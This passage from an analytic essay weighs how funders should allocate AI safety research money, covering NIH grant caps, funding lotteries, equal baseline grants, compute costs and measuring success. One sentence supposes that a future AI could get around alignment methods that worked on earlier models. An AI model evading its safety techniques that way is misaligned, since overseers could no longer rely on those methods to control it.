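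Reputation and acquaintance seem to count for a lot. Coefficient Giving usually approaches grantees itself, and it approved Jacob Tsimerman's institute in only twelve days. Even in the Alignment Project's open call, staff assessed the strength of each team as well as its ideas. Since UK AISI hasn't published a list of unsuccessful applicants, outsiders can't tell whether people at famous universities won more often than others with equally good ideas.

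None of this proves bias, because a grantmaker who has watched someone work for three years knows things that no proposal contains, and so does a researcher who has supervised that person on a training fellowship. But relying on such knowledge can miss good applicants whom neither the funder nor its trusted mentors know. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would do excellent work. Trusted mentors vouch for half of the excellent ones and for 5 per cent of the others. The funder then has 95 recommended applicants, 50 of them excellent, and 905 others, of whom 50 are also excellent. A busy grantmaker will sensibly start with the 95, where more than half are excellent, and may never get to the 905, where only about one in eighteen is. If this year's grantees become next year's mentors, the same kinds of people will keep getting recommended.

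Fellowships raise a further problem because they both teach people and select them. If former fellows do well, that could reflect good mentoring, good selection, or funders who treat the fellowship as a qualification. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help separate these explanations.

Personal judgement can also help outsiders, as when four people with their own Manifund budgets backed Timaeus when it was starting out. But nobody has counted how many similar grants failed.

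If findings from other fields carry over, prestige should matter more in AI safety than in most sciences. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found that an honour helped papers of uncertain quality most, and safety researchers still disagree about what good work looks like. Tomkins and colleagues found the largest advantage for authors at top companies, where many AI safety applicants have worked. A funder could learn a lot by recording whether anyone on its staff already knew each applicant and comparing success rates. No large funder seems to publish this comparison.

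## Caps, lotteries and equal shares where they have been tried

If reviewers can rank proposals only roughly, and past winners keep an advantage that came partly from luck, a funder can change its rules instead of trying to judge better. A cap limits how much one researcher can hold, to keep money from piling up on a few people. A partial lottery settles close decisions by chance, because reviewers can't rank those proposals reliably. An equal baseline grant gives every qualified researcher the same sum without a competition, mainly to save the time and money a competition takes.

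The NIH is the largest funder to have considered a general cap on grants per researcher. It has done so twice.

### The 2017 plan

In January 2017 the NIH introduced an index of how much grant support each researcher held, according to Becker Medical Library's *NIH Grant Support Index (GSI) and Other Metrics*. By May it had renamed it the Grant Support Index and planned to use it to limit how much support each researcher could hold. NIH (2017) gave two main reasons, that a tenth of its investigators received over 40 per cent of its money and that several studies, including Fortin and Currie's, had found diminishing returns.

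The index gave each grant points for its type, complexity and size. The Association of American Medical Colleges told its members that an R01 counted as seven points, and that other grants counted for more or less depending on how much of the investigator's attention they seemed to need. The limit was 21 points, or three R01s. Applicants whose new grant would push their total above 21 had to explain in the application how they would cut back their existing grants. The NIH expected to affect about 6 per cent of its investigators and to free money for about 1,600 new awards.

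The NIH chose points over dollars because some research costs more than other research. Wahls objected that only about one in five investigators with more than $1 million a year held more than three such grants, so most of the best-funded people would have kept all their funding. This objection may be a little unfair, since the index gave some large grants extra points. He also called 1,600 awards trivial compared with the almost 50,000 competitive grants the NIH was already supporting.

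On 8 June, after five weeks, the NIH dropped its plan to limit grants per person. Its advisory panel of about 15 senior academics had largely opposed the plan, according to Basken (2017) in *NIH Abandons Plan to Limit Per-Person Grant Awards*. The agency's director, Francis Collins, told reporters that "we didn't have sufficient confidence in it", Kwon reports in *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized*.

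In its place the NIH promised money for newer researchers who had narrowly missed out. Tabak's *Enhancing Stewardship* (2017), the slides for the announcement, lists 531 well-scored R01 applications that the NIH turned down in 2016. Of these, 193 came from early-career researchers, 263 from people with no more than ten years as a principal investigator who were about to lose all their NIH funding, and 75 from people at the same career stage who wanted a second grant. Funding them all would cost about $210 million in the first year, or roughly $395,000 each. A new group would join each year, so the yearly cost would reach about $1.1 billion after five years. Kwon gives this figure as the five-year total, but the slides show it as the yearly cost.

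The money was to come from the existing budget, so other researchers would still lose funding. Researchers with four grants could see at once that a cap would take one away, but nobody could tell whose application would fail because an institute had moved money to newcomers. Good Science Project draws a similar lesson about politics, and thinks the NIH would do better to ask for an extra $2–3 billion for newer investigators than to take grants from the most influential scientists. That is good advice when a budget is growing, as AI safety philanthropy is, but a funder with a fixed budget can't follow it.

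### The 2026 proposal

In June 2026 the NIH returned with a simpler rule, which its *Feedback Sought* (2026) presents as one possible approach. The rule would limit each person to four, three or two research project grants as a principal investigator, including grants with several principal investigators. The table combines the NIH's estimates for each version with its figures on how many grants people held in 2025.

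| Cap | Investigators above it | Money freed | Share of project-grant money | Extra grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | $1.28bn | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | 3.6% | $2.04bn | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | 10.7% | $3.53bn | 13.3% | 5,230 |

Under the NIH's preferred method, researchers above the cap would give up one grant each time they renewed another, until they reached the limit. The alternative is to make everyone comply within a year. In both cases the university could end a grant early or ask the NIH to transfer it to someone else. In one NIH example, a researcher with too many grants passes an R01 to an assistant professor in another department. That might help the assistant professor a great deal, but the money stays at the same university, so none of it becomes available to outside applicants. If universities mostly transferred grants instead of ending them, the sums in the table would be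 far too high.

The rule is also crude because it counts a small two-year exploratory grant the same as a programme grant with several projects and a budget of millions. Under a cap of two, a researcher with three small grants would have to give one up, while a researcher with two very large ones would lose nothing. The 2017 index was meant to avoid this problem.

Nearly 3,300 people and organisations commented on the proposed cap. NIH's summary, *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, lists 40 per cent of them as opposed, 32 per cent as mixed, 27 per cent as in favour and about 1 per cent as neutral. It also reports which cap each group preferred.

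| Preferred cap | Supporters | Mixed views | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 7% | under 1% |
| 3 | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 4 | 5% | 44% | 33% |
| No cap | 0% | 4% | 50% |

When each column is weighted by the size of its group, about two thirds of all respondents named some cap and only about a fifth wanted none. So respondents were less hostile to a cap than the 40 per cent figure makes them look, although opponents who chose a cap of four may have done so because it would have the least effect. The NIH points out that this was not a scientific survey, since it heard only from people who chose to write.

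The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), which represents 21 scientific societies, gave conditional support to a cap. FASEB (2026) recommended a limit of three grants, because it would affect the 3.6 per cent of investigators with four or more but not the much larger group with an R01 and a smaller grant. It wanted the NIH to phase the cap in as grants came up for renewal, to count shared grants as fractions according to each person's budget, effort or role, and to make exceptions for people who run shared resources such as biobanks. It also warned that researchers could evade the cap by moving work into types of grant it doesn't count, and that universities could do so by naming a junior colleague as "PI of record" while the senior one stayed in charge.

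The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2026) agreed with the aim of a cap but feared that it would harm productive laboratories and discourage collaboration. It asked instead for policies that directly raise funding for early- and mid-career researchers, an approach close to the one the NIH chose in 2017.

The most common alternative, in around 750 responses, was to cap dollars instead of grants. A dollar cap fits the evidence better, because nearly all the studies of diminishing returns measure money. It would also limit researchers who hold two very large grants, and it would remove the incentive to bundle several projects into one big application, which respondents on both sides expected a cap on the number of grants to create. But it would hit expensive fields hardest, which is why the NIH avoided a dollar cap in 2017. Setting a different cap for each field would help, but it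 would cause repeated disputes about which field a project belongs to.

The NIH had not adopted any cap by early December 2026. It has said only that the comments will inform its next steps and that it will share more later.

Even a well-designed cap frees money without helping reviewers decide who should get it, and it gives them more work because somebody has to check who really runs each project. Its effect also depends on what the funder counts. Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment to Resolution is a single grant, so a limit of two, three or four grants per recipient wouldn't restrict it.

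### What a competition costs

Every competition takes time that applicants and reviewers could spend on research. Herbert, Barnett, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed people who had applied to Australia's main medical research funder in 2012. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days. They estimated that all 3,727 proposals together took about 550 working years, worth A$66 million in salaries. Only about a fifth were funded, so applicants spent nearly nine months of work for each grant awarded. Those who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to succeed.

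Most of this cost is applicants' time, which doesn't appear in the funder's accounts alongside reviewers' fees and staff time. Some of that time isn't wasted, since writing a plan can improve the research even if nobody funds it.

Reviewers' time is running short too. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications in a single round, each of which gets three written critiques. To cope, panels now discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of applications instead of about half. They label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and the NIH still considers those for funding. The NIH had already limited each person to six applications a year (NIH, 2025). This cap addresses reviewers' workload, not the concentration of money, since somebody with six successful applications could still keep all six grants.

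Funders can also reduce the time spent on applications by asking for less at the start. Suppose that a short application takes five days and a full proposal takes another 25. If all 800 Alignment Project applicants had written full proposals, they would have spent 24,000 days. With 800 short applications and 101 full ones, they would have spent about 6,500. Staff may then have to reject most applicants on very little information, as UK AISI did with about seven in eight.

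### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers first score the proposals, as in any other competition. The funder then funds the clearly outstanding ones, rejects the clearly weak ones, and draws lots among the rest until the money runs out. With 100 proposals and money for 20, for instance, a panel might fund the best eight outright, reject 50, and draw lots among the other 42 for the remaining 12 grants, giving each a 29 per cent chance.

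The difficult part of a funding lottery is deciding which proposals go into the draw. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott, Salanti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a statistical method. Its model estimates each proposal's rank, adjusting for some reviewers marking more harshly than others, and calculates a margin of uncertainty around it. A proposal goes into the draw if that margin crosses the funding line, because the reviewers haven't really settled whether it deserves money. The draw shrinks when reviewers agree.

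The quality lost to a lottery depends heavily on how wide the draw is. In the earlier example, three reviewers had a combined reliability of 0.61 and the funder could pay for a tenth of the proposals. Choosing strictly by score gave 78 per cent of the gain in quality that perfect selection would give. Drawing lots among the whole top-scoring fifth would reduce that to about 62 per cent. Funding the top 5 per cent outright and drawing lots among the next 10 per cent for the remaining grants would reduce it only to about 75 per cent.

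In this example, a narrow draw worsens the selection only slightly, but it never improves it, because the calculation assumes that reviewers are right on average. If reviewers favour famous names or safe ideas, a draw can correct for that, at least among the proposals they let through. It could also save time. And it can make a grant's effect easier to measure than comparing people just above and below a cut-off would, because the winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck.

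#### New Zealand

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to use a lottery. Since 2013 its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, have paid for unconventional ideas. A panel that doesn't know the applicants' names checks whether each proposal is workable and could be transformative, and every proposal that passes goes into the draw without being ranked.

Liu, Choy, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed people who had applied between 2013 and 2019. Of the 325 invited, 126 (39 per cent) answered. Among respondents, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent didn't. For other kinds of grant, 40 per cent accepted one and 37 per cent didn't. Applicants who had won funding liked the lottery more than those who hadn't. Because the response rate was low, the most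 annoyed or most grateful applicants may be overrepresented.

More importantly, most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which counts against one of the main theoretical arguments for lotteries. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, calculate that when few proposals can win, the effort applicants waste may be worth about as much as the research the grants pay for. Applicants polish their proposals to get ahead of one another, and the polishing largely cancels out. A lottery should weaken that incentive, because extra polish doesn't help once a proposal qualifies for the draw. But applicants don't know in advance how much is enough, so perhaps they keep polishing. Much of any time saved would probably come from shorter forms, with or without a lottery.

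#### Switzerland

The Swiss National Science Foundation first used lots for fellowships that let young researchers work abroad, and since 2021 it has allowed all its panels to draw lots when they can't decide between proposals. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser, Heyard and colleagues, 2021) compared the official process with a simpler one on the same 134 applications. In the official process, two reviewers scored each application, and the panel met to discuss the unclear cases and drew lots for eight of them. The simpler process had no meeting and used only the scores, with lots for ties.

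The simpler process, which used only the two reviewers' scores, reached the same decision as the official one in 87 per cent of cases. That figure is somewhat inflated because the official decision also drew on those scores. Among the applications that the panel had discussed, where the meeting might have mattered, the two processes agreed in 73 per cent of cases. With the simpler process, the foundation could have halved its evaluation costs and saved 31 hours of meetings.

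Most of that saving came from dropping the meeting rather than from the draw, though the draw makes the meeting easier to skip. Nobody yet knows whether the applicants on whom the two methods disagreed would have done better or worse than those the panel chose. Eight draws are far too few to measure what the fellowships achieved.

#### Britain and Germany

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in 2022 with its small research grants of up to £10,000. Reviewers decide only whether each proposal is good enough, and a draw picks the winners. The Academy has reported more applications and a wider mix of winners, by both ethnic background and institution. This is encouraging for anyone worried about prestige, but the selection method and the pool of applicants changed at the same time. The draw may have removed reviewers' preferences among the good proposals,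 or it may have attracted people who used to think they had no chance. In the second case, the extra applications also mean more work for reviewers and, unless the budget grows, a lower chance for each applicant.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried a partial lottery in 2017 for its scheme for daring ideas. A jury chose its favourites, and a draw then picked further winners from the remaining proposals that met the standard. A funder that does this with enough grants can later compare the two groups. If they did equally well, the jury's ranking added nothing beyond the first screening, and the funder could stop paying for it.

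None of these schemes has shown that lotteries lead to better or worse research. The grants are also small, so the results provide little evidence on whether to allocate a £5 million award by lottery. Lotteries don't limit how much funding one person holds unless the funder adds a cap.

### Equal shares without a competition

A more radical idea is to fund every qualified researcher. In *Cost of the NSERC Science Grant Peer Review System...*, Gordon and Poulin (2009) estimated that preparing an application to Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) and having it rejected cost about C$40,000 in 2007. The average grant was C$30,000. They argued that Canada could therefore give all qualified researchers a baseline grant for the same money. Universities would still control quality when they hired and promoted people, and journals when they reviewed papers.

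Roorda (2009) replied in the same journal that the real cost of review was less than 5 per cent of the proposed grant, and Gordon and Poulin stood by their claim. One problem with the claim is that it compares a one-off cost with a yearly sum. These grants usually ran for five years, so even an application that cost C$40,000 cost only C$8,000 for each year of support, well below C$30,000. The savings would also be mostly professors' hours, which universities pay for, so abolishing applications would give professors more time for research but would not add to the council's budget.

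Critics had objected that equal shares of research funding would be too small to be useful. Vaesen and Katzav (2017) examined this objection in *How much would each researcher receive...?* by dividing competitively awarded government funding equally among existing academic staff. Each researcher would get about €500,000 over five years in the Netherlands, $600,000 in the United States and £360,000 in Britain. They calculated that researchers could on average keep as many PhD students and postdoctoral researchers as they have now and still have money for travel and equipment, though not much in Britain.

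That answers the objection for an average researcher in an average subject, but not for expensive work. The American share is about $120,000 a year, less than a third of the $400,000 at which Wahls estimates an extra dollar brings the highest return in biomedicine. Vaesen and Katzav also estimated separate Dutch shares for cheap, middling and expensive disciplines, which helps, but no equal share would cover the cost of a telescope. The number of claimants wouldn't stay fixed either, because universities would have a strong reason to appoint more people if each one came with a guaranteed grant.

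Equal shares nearly eliminate the cost of review, prevent anyone from accumulating grants, and avoid relying on unreliable rankings. But they also give up selection, which wastes money if researchers differ widely in productivity. Professors in Bertolotti and colleagues' survey believed that those at the 90th percentile were about 30 times as productive as those at the 10th. Even if the true figure is far smaller, equal shares would put a lot of money where it achieves little.

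The idea also relies on someone else having decided who is qualified. Universities do this for professors, but many people in AI safety have no university post, and many people would claim to work on the subject if that guaranteed them a grant. If UK AISI had divided the Alignment Project's £27 million equally among its 800 applicants, each would have received about £34,000, less than the smallest award it made. Dividing it among the 101 shortlisted applicants would have given each about £267,000, which is plenty for a theorist and too little for some experimental teams, but it would have required only one round of judging.

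## How far findings from other sciences apply to AI safety

The evidence on grant size comes mostly from studies of university scientists, many of them in biomedicine, who publish for other university scientists. AI safety researchers need different equipment, often depend on the companies whose products they study, and may have less time. Some of these differences favour larger grants, others favour more, smaller grants, and there is little evidence for most of them.

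### Who does the research

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability produced between January 2020 and March 2025, 795 from six American universities and 383 from five AI companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

The table shows some of Strauss and colleagues' figures for all research on generative AI, not only safety. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

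| Institution | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 19 |

Citation counts don't show that richer groups do more influential research. Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, ranks barely above the University of Washington. The companies at the top also write about products that many other researchers use, and reviewers tend to favour authors from famous companies. Strauss and colleagues also noticed that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. A small share of papers clearly receives a large share of the citations in this field, as in biomedicine.

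The count leaves out nonprofits such as Redwood Research and every university outside the United States, so it can't show what share of AI safety research comes from companies. It also includes work on bias and medical errors that many AI safety funders would not count.

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in the field. The students picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 that people in the field treat as essential, and found 1,815 different authors at 363 institutions. That is at least nine authors per paper on average, so influential safety papers don't mostly come from people working alone. However, a few papers with very long author lists may raise the average, and a paper's nine authors may come from several small groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most of these papers, but elite universities had more connections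 to the rest of the field.

Neither dataset records how much money each paper needed. Nobody seems to have traced the safety methods developers now use back to the grants and groups behind them. Such a study would be the most useful evidence for a funder deciding between large and small grants.

### The smallest grant that works

Wahls estimates that an extra dollar achieves the most when a researcher receives about $400,000 a year. That figure reflects the price of laboratory staff and supplies. In AI safety, the price of computing may matter more, and it is changing quickly.

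According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the list prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, about the same as the average Alignment Project award of £450,000. So half of OpenAI's researchers were using AI at a rate that would exhaust an average award in a year or less.

The next table converts other kinds of support into days of AI use at that rate.

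| Support | Amount | Working days at $2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, largest credit award | $50,000 | 21 |
| Alignment Project, smallest award | £50,000 (about $67,000) | 28 |
| One person-year at the Long-Term Future Fund | about $100,000 | 42 |
| Alignment Project, average award | £450,000 (about $600,000) | 250 |
| Alignment Project, largest award | £1 million (about $1.33 million) | 556 |
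| Coefficient Giving, average grant from its main AI fund in 2026 | $3.2 million | 1,333 |

List prices overstate what OpenAI pays, since it runs its own models and doesn't charge itself a profit margin. Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI points out that this makes the company's advantage over outsiders hard to measure. Three researchers working this way for two years would use $3.6 million of AI at list prices. If the true cost is a quarter of that, they would still use $900,000, which is 50% more than the average award.

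The true cost may be higher, however. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as a single pool divided among research, customers and other uses. Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded capacity. If OpenAI is in the same position, it can't sell the computing time that researchers use, and the list price is a fairer measure of what it gives up.

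Grantees don't always have to pay list prices for computing. The Alignment Project gives computing credits as well as cash, and Amazon Web Services, a large provider of cloud computing, is one of its backers. A funder that negotiates credits for all its grantees can get them much more computing from small grants than each could get alone.

The comparison will also become outdated quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the median for OpenAI researchers was a little over $600 a day by mid-August 2026, so it had roughly quadrupled by the November report. Emberson estimates a similar growth rate from a statistical fit in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Twelve more monthly doublings would take the median to almost $10 million a day, so the growth must slow soon, but nobody knows at what level.

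A lot of safety research needs far less than this. A policy researcher comparing national laws, or a student studying the inner workings of a small model on one rented machine, mostly needs a salary. The Foresight Institute's typical grants can pay for months of such work.

Testing AI agents is different because the cost grows with the number of models, tasks and repeat runs. Suppose a team tests five models on 100 long tasks and runs each task ten times because the results vary. At $20 a run, one round of 5,000 runs costs $100,000, and the team will need several rounds to fix mistakes in its own tests. Training a new model, as LawZero plans to do, costs far more.

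Policy research and AI testing need separate estimates of the minimum workable grant. A funder who applied the biomedical threshold to both would give policy researchers more than they could use and testing teams too little. Computing costs are a reason to concentrate funding only for testing, and even there a shared budget for computing credits might meet the need.

### When AI does part of the research

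AI now does some of the work that grants used to pay people to do. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Over the summer the agents ran for 3.1 working days for every working day of a human employee, according to Mink.

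Whether this makes small grants more valuable depends on how much AI adds to a researcher's output and what it costs. Suppose a researcher costs $100,000 a year and $50,000 of AI use doubles their output. With $3 million, a funder could pay for a year's work by 30 researchers without AI or 20 with it, and those 20 would produce as much as 40 without it. The funder would make fewer, larger grants if it paid for AI, though they would still be small by Coefficient's standards.

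In general, AI use has to raise output by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of the grant. If a grant for one researcher costs $100,000 without AI, spending another $50,000 on AI must raise output by more than 50 per cent. At OpenAI's $600,000, AI would have to make the researcher seven times as productive, since the same money could pay for seven researchers without AI. If the real cost of AI were a quarter of $600,000, the researcher would need to be 2.5 times as productive.

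Nobody can say with much confidence whether AI meets either threshold. METR (2026) explains that the ideal test would compare researchers' productivity with and without AI, but that this experiment is very hard to run accurately. Researchers have made their own estimates, but people may be poor judges of their own speed. An agent might also do well on benchmarks made of textbook problems without being able to improve the highly tuned methods that leading companies use.

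OpenAI's spending doesn't settle the question either. Its researchers presumably don't pay for their own AI use, so they have reason to run agents even on tasks worth much less than $2,400 a day. An outsider with a tenth of the budget could drop those tasks first. The professors whom Bertolotti and colleagues surveyed mostly had elasticities of output to money between 0.2 and 0.6. If the same were true of AI spending, a tenth of the budget would still give between 25 and 63 per cent of the output, and spreading the budget would produce more research in total than giving it all to one person.

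There are two reasons to be less optimistic about outsiders. Employees of the leading companies use the strongest models before anyone else, and Mink adds that this gives them time to adapt their working methods to those models. The calculation about seven researchers also assumes that seven good researchers are available. If only two are, the funder has no better use for the remaining money than paying for those two to use AI.

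### Less time

The studies of early-career grants followed people for eight or ten years, and a grant that kept someone in research was still producing benefits at the end. Most biomedical funders can wait that long, but many people in AI safety think the most dangerous period could arrive sooner.

Gan models a single company that divides its computing between improving its AI, making it safer and serving customers. In the starting scenario, 50 per cent goes to improving the AI, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers, and the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the top experts. Danger rises as the AI improves, but safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk, so early safety work protects against more than late work does. When Gan moved computing from customers to safety research and used it disproportionately early, the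 modelled chance of a catastrophe fell from 75 to 51 per cent. Under more optimistic assumptions, it fell from 25 to 14 per cent. Customers lost about two months' worth of service.

Those percentages come from a scenario based on judgements about risk, not data, and early work is valuable in it partly because it assumes that knowledge reduces all later risk. As a simpler example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percentage points this year, 10 next year and 15 the year after, and a new safety method would halve whatever risk remains when it is ready. The method would remove 12.5 points if it took one year to develop and 7.5 if it took two. A newcomer who needs an extra year to learn the subject would then have to produce two thirds more useful results per pound than an established group for a grant to be worth the same.

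If the same 30 points of risk were spread evenly over ten years, a method ready after one year would remove 13.5 points and one ready after two would remove 12. The newcomer would need only an eighth more results to make up for the extra year. How strongly a funder prefers established groups should therefore depend heavily on how soon it expects the danger, and reasonable people's estimates of that differ by many years.

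Urgency is also a reason to avoid slow competitions. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards, more than a third of the 18 months in Gan's scenario. Urgency also favours funding people who are ready to begin, though not necessarily through large grants. An experienced researcher can start work the day after winning £50,000, while a new organisation with £50 million may spend its first year hiring.

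### Not knowing which approach will work

Like AI safety researchers, biomedical researchers often don't know which idea will succeed, but they can usually find out by testing a drug in a trial. Researchers who want to align an AI far more capable than people can't test their method on that AI, because nobody has built it yet. A technique may work on every current model and fail on the first one capable enough to get around it.

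The range of ideas is also wide. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organizes about 800 links into an overview of the field and notes the standing criticisms of different approaches. Its compilers say they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry, so the review is better evidence of how many approaches exist than of which ones deserve funding.

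This is a stronger reason for variety than anything in the biomedical evidence, but it supports a variety of approaches rather than of people, which a few large grants to groups with unrelated theories could also provide. Small grants help mainly because they are a good way to find out cheaply whether an odd idea deserves a large grant.

Uncertainty is a poor reason to delay, though. Gan also found that, in the cases he tested, a regulator would lose little by fixing the share of computing for safety research before learning how well that research works, unless the research also sped up AI progress. That result concerns how much to spend on safety research rather than which ideas to fund, but a funder who waits for the field to agree on an approach could wait too long.

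### Too few people to choose and supervise

The NIH relies on thousands of outside scientists to review its applications. AI safety funders have small staffs and a small field to draw reviewers from, and many of the best reviewers are also applicants or mentors, or work for the companies that the research concerns.

Luke Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million a year in grants for a new grantmaker at Coefficient gives a rough cost for this shortage, about $120,000 in grants per working day. A grantmaker who spends two days properly checking a £50,000 application uses time that could have moved $240,000. A small grant doesn't have this hidden cost to the funder in a competition with unpaid or low-paid reviewers.

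The shortage of grantmakers pushes large funders towards larger grants, but it is fixable. The thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which about 60 grantmakers could distribute if each handled $30 million.

Senior researchers are harder to produce, and there is no good count of how many the field has. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred.

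*What holds AI safety together?* suggests that the field relies heavily on a few researchers. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of the quarter who most often linked otherwise unconnected researchers. Most of them had moved between universities and industry mid-career. One commenter thought universities looked central partly because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and mentioned that one such programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. The students who did the study agreed that this could distort its map of the field.

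In biomedicine, extra money leads to more papers largely because professors use it to hire students and postdoctoral researchers, who are plentiful. The same money may achieve less in AI safety if there are too few supervisors. Suppose 40 senior researchers can each supervise five newcomers. After 200 small grants to newcomers, further ones would pay people to work alone. But a large grant wouldn't add a supervisor either, and might only move one from another group.

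So this shortage weakens both cases. It is a reason to fund whatever lets senior people supervise more, such as paying universities to release them from teaching, and to let grants follow researchers who change employer. It also makes very small grants for unsupervised work less promising than the biomedical studies of fellowships suggest, because those fellows typically worked in an established laboratory.

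### Depending on the companies

A biologist can license the NIH's line of mouse cancer cells, but there is no equivalent for an unreleased AI model or for the records of how millions of people use a released one. Strauss and colleagues list information that only AI companies can see, including users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models and the results of internal tests. Outsiders mostly study public models, incidents that reach the press and a few old collections of conversations.

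The subjects of the papers are consistent with this. Only 6 per cent of the universities' papers on generative AI and 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses or with problems such as misinformation, persuasion and made-up answers. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. The companies have the data but little reason to publish embarrassing findings, while the universities have reason to publish them but lack the data. The paper counts also can't rule out that some researchers find other subjects more interesting.

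Companies also don't publish all their research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been protecting its competitive position. An outside group may therefore spend a grant repeating an experiment that a company has already done but not published.

AI companies tend to give access to a few trusted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such a programme can include only a handful of groups, and they need good security, lawyers and staff who can work away from home for weeks. Funding for this work is therefore hard to spread widely, and the funder's main choice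 is whether to support two groups or six.

Strauss and colleagues propose a system of access to company data that would suit small grantees better. Companies would provide data that protects users' privacy, verified academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. If governments required this, a researcher with a £50,000 grant could do work that is now nearly impossible. A public funder might get more from negotiating access once for all its grantees than from raising each grant by 10 per cent.

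### Safety results that also speed up AI

Research on heart disease seldom makes heart disease worse, but some AI safety research does add to the risks it is meant to reduce. A method that makes a model do what people want also makes it a better product. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. Training models from human feedback made them easier to direct, but also helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers worry about.

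Public grants can have the same effect. UK AISI says that Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project on predictable training will also test whether a technical change inside the model speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, developers will have a more predictable and cheaper method.

In Gan's model, slowing AI progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of AI arrives, but it also exposes people for longer to the AI that already exists. Faster progress can therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on how much of the danger comes from building stronger systems and how much from using them. Most funders would still want to know whether a safety grant is likely to speed up AI before they pay for it, and reviewers may not be able to tell.

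The more immediate problem for a funder that borrows methods from biomedicine is that citation counts favour safety research that also makes models more profitable. Model builders will widely cite a technique that makes models both safer and more profitable, while a result that only exposes a danger may interest a few dozen people. Ranking AI safety grants by citations per pound would favour the work that companies had most reason to fund themselves.

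The side effect probably favours larger grants for a small class of projects. A permanent organisation with secure computers can withhold a result, or share it only with developers who will use it for safety. A student on a one-year stipend needs a publication to get the next job, and if a funder supports many such students, each will decide separately what is safe to release. Most theoretical, policy and evaluation work carries little of this risk, so a funder could ask for publication plans only from the few projects where the risk is substantial.

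## How to tell whether a safety research portfolio is working

Citations favour safety work that also makes AI products better, so a funder needs other ways to judge its grants. Paper counts are no better, and AI is making them less reliable. Good Science Project objects to guiding the NIH by paper counts because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once people aim for it. Researchers can now raise their paper counts easily, because AI agents can run experiments and draft text. If papers per grant double in a year, a funder can't tell whether its grantees learned twice as much or bought better software. Comparing grantees with unfunded researchers in the same year removes only part of the problem, because grants also pay for AI use.

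Funders ultimately want to prevent harm, but nobody can count the harms that were prevented. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, and a research programme would halve that chance if it succeeded. The chance of five years without an accident is 59 per cent if the research failed and 77 per cent if it worked. Someone who initially thought success and failure equally likely should therefore raise their estimate of success to only about 57 per cent after five years without an accident.

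### Safety scores that rise on their own

Funders could look instead at whether AI models do better on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave. But many of these scores rise whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strong this relationship is across 26 chat models. The researchers combined each model's scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into a single capability score. They weighted the tests so that the combined score differed as much as possible between models, and it captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores. They then measured how closely the ranking of models by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

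| Benchmark | Intended to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
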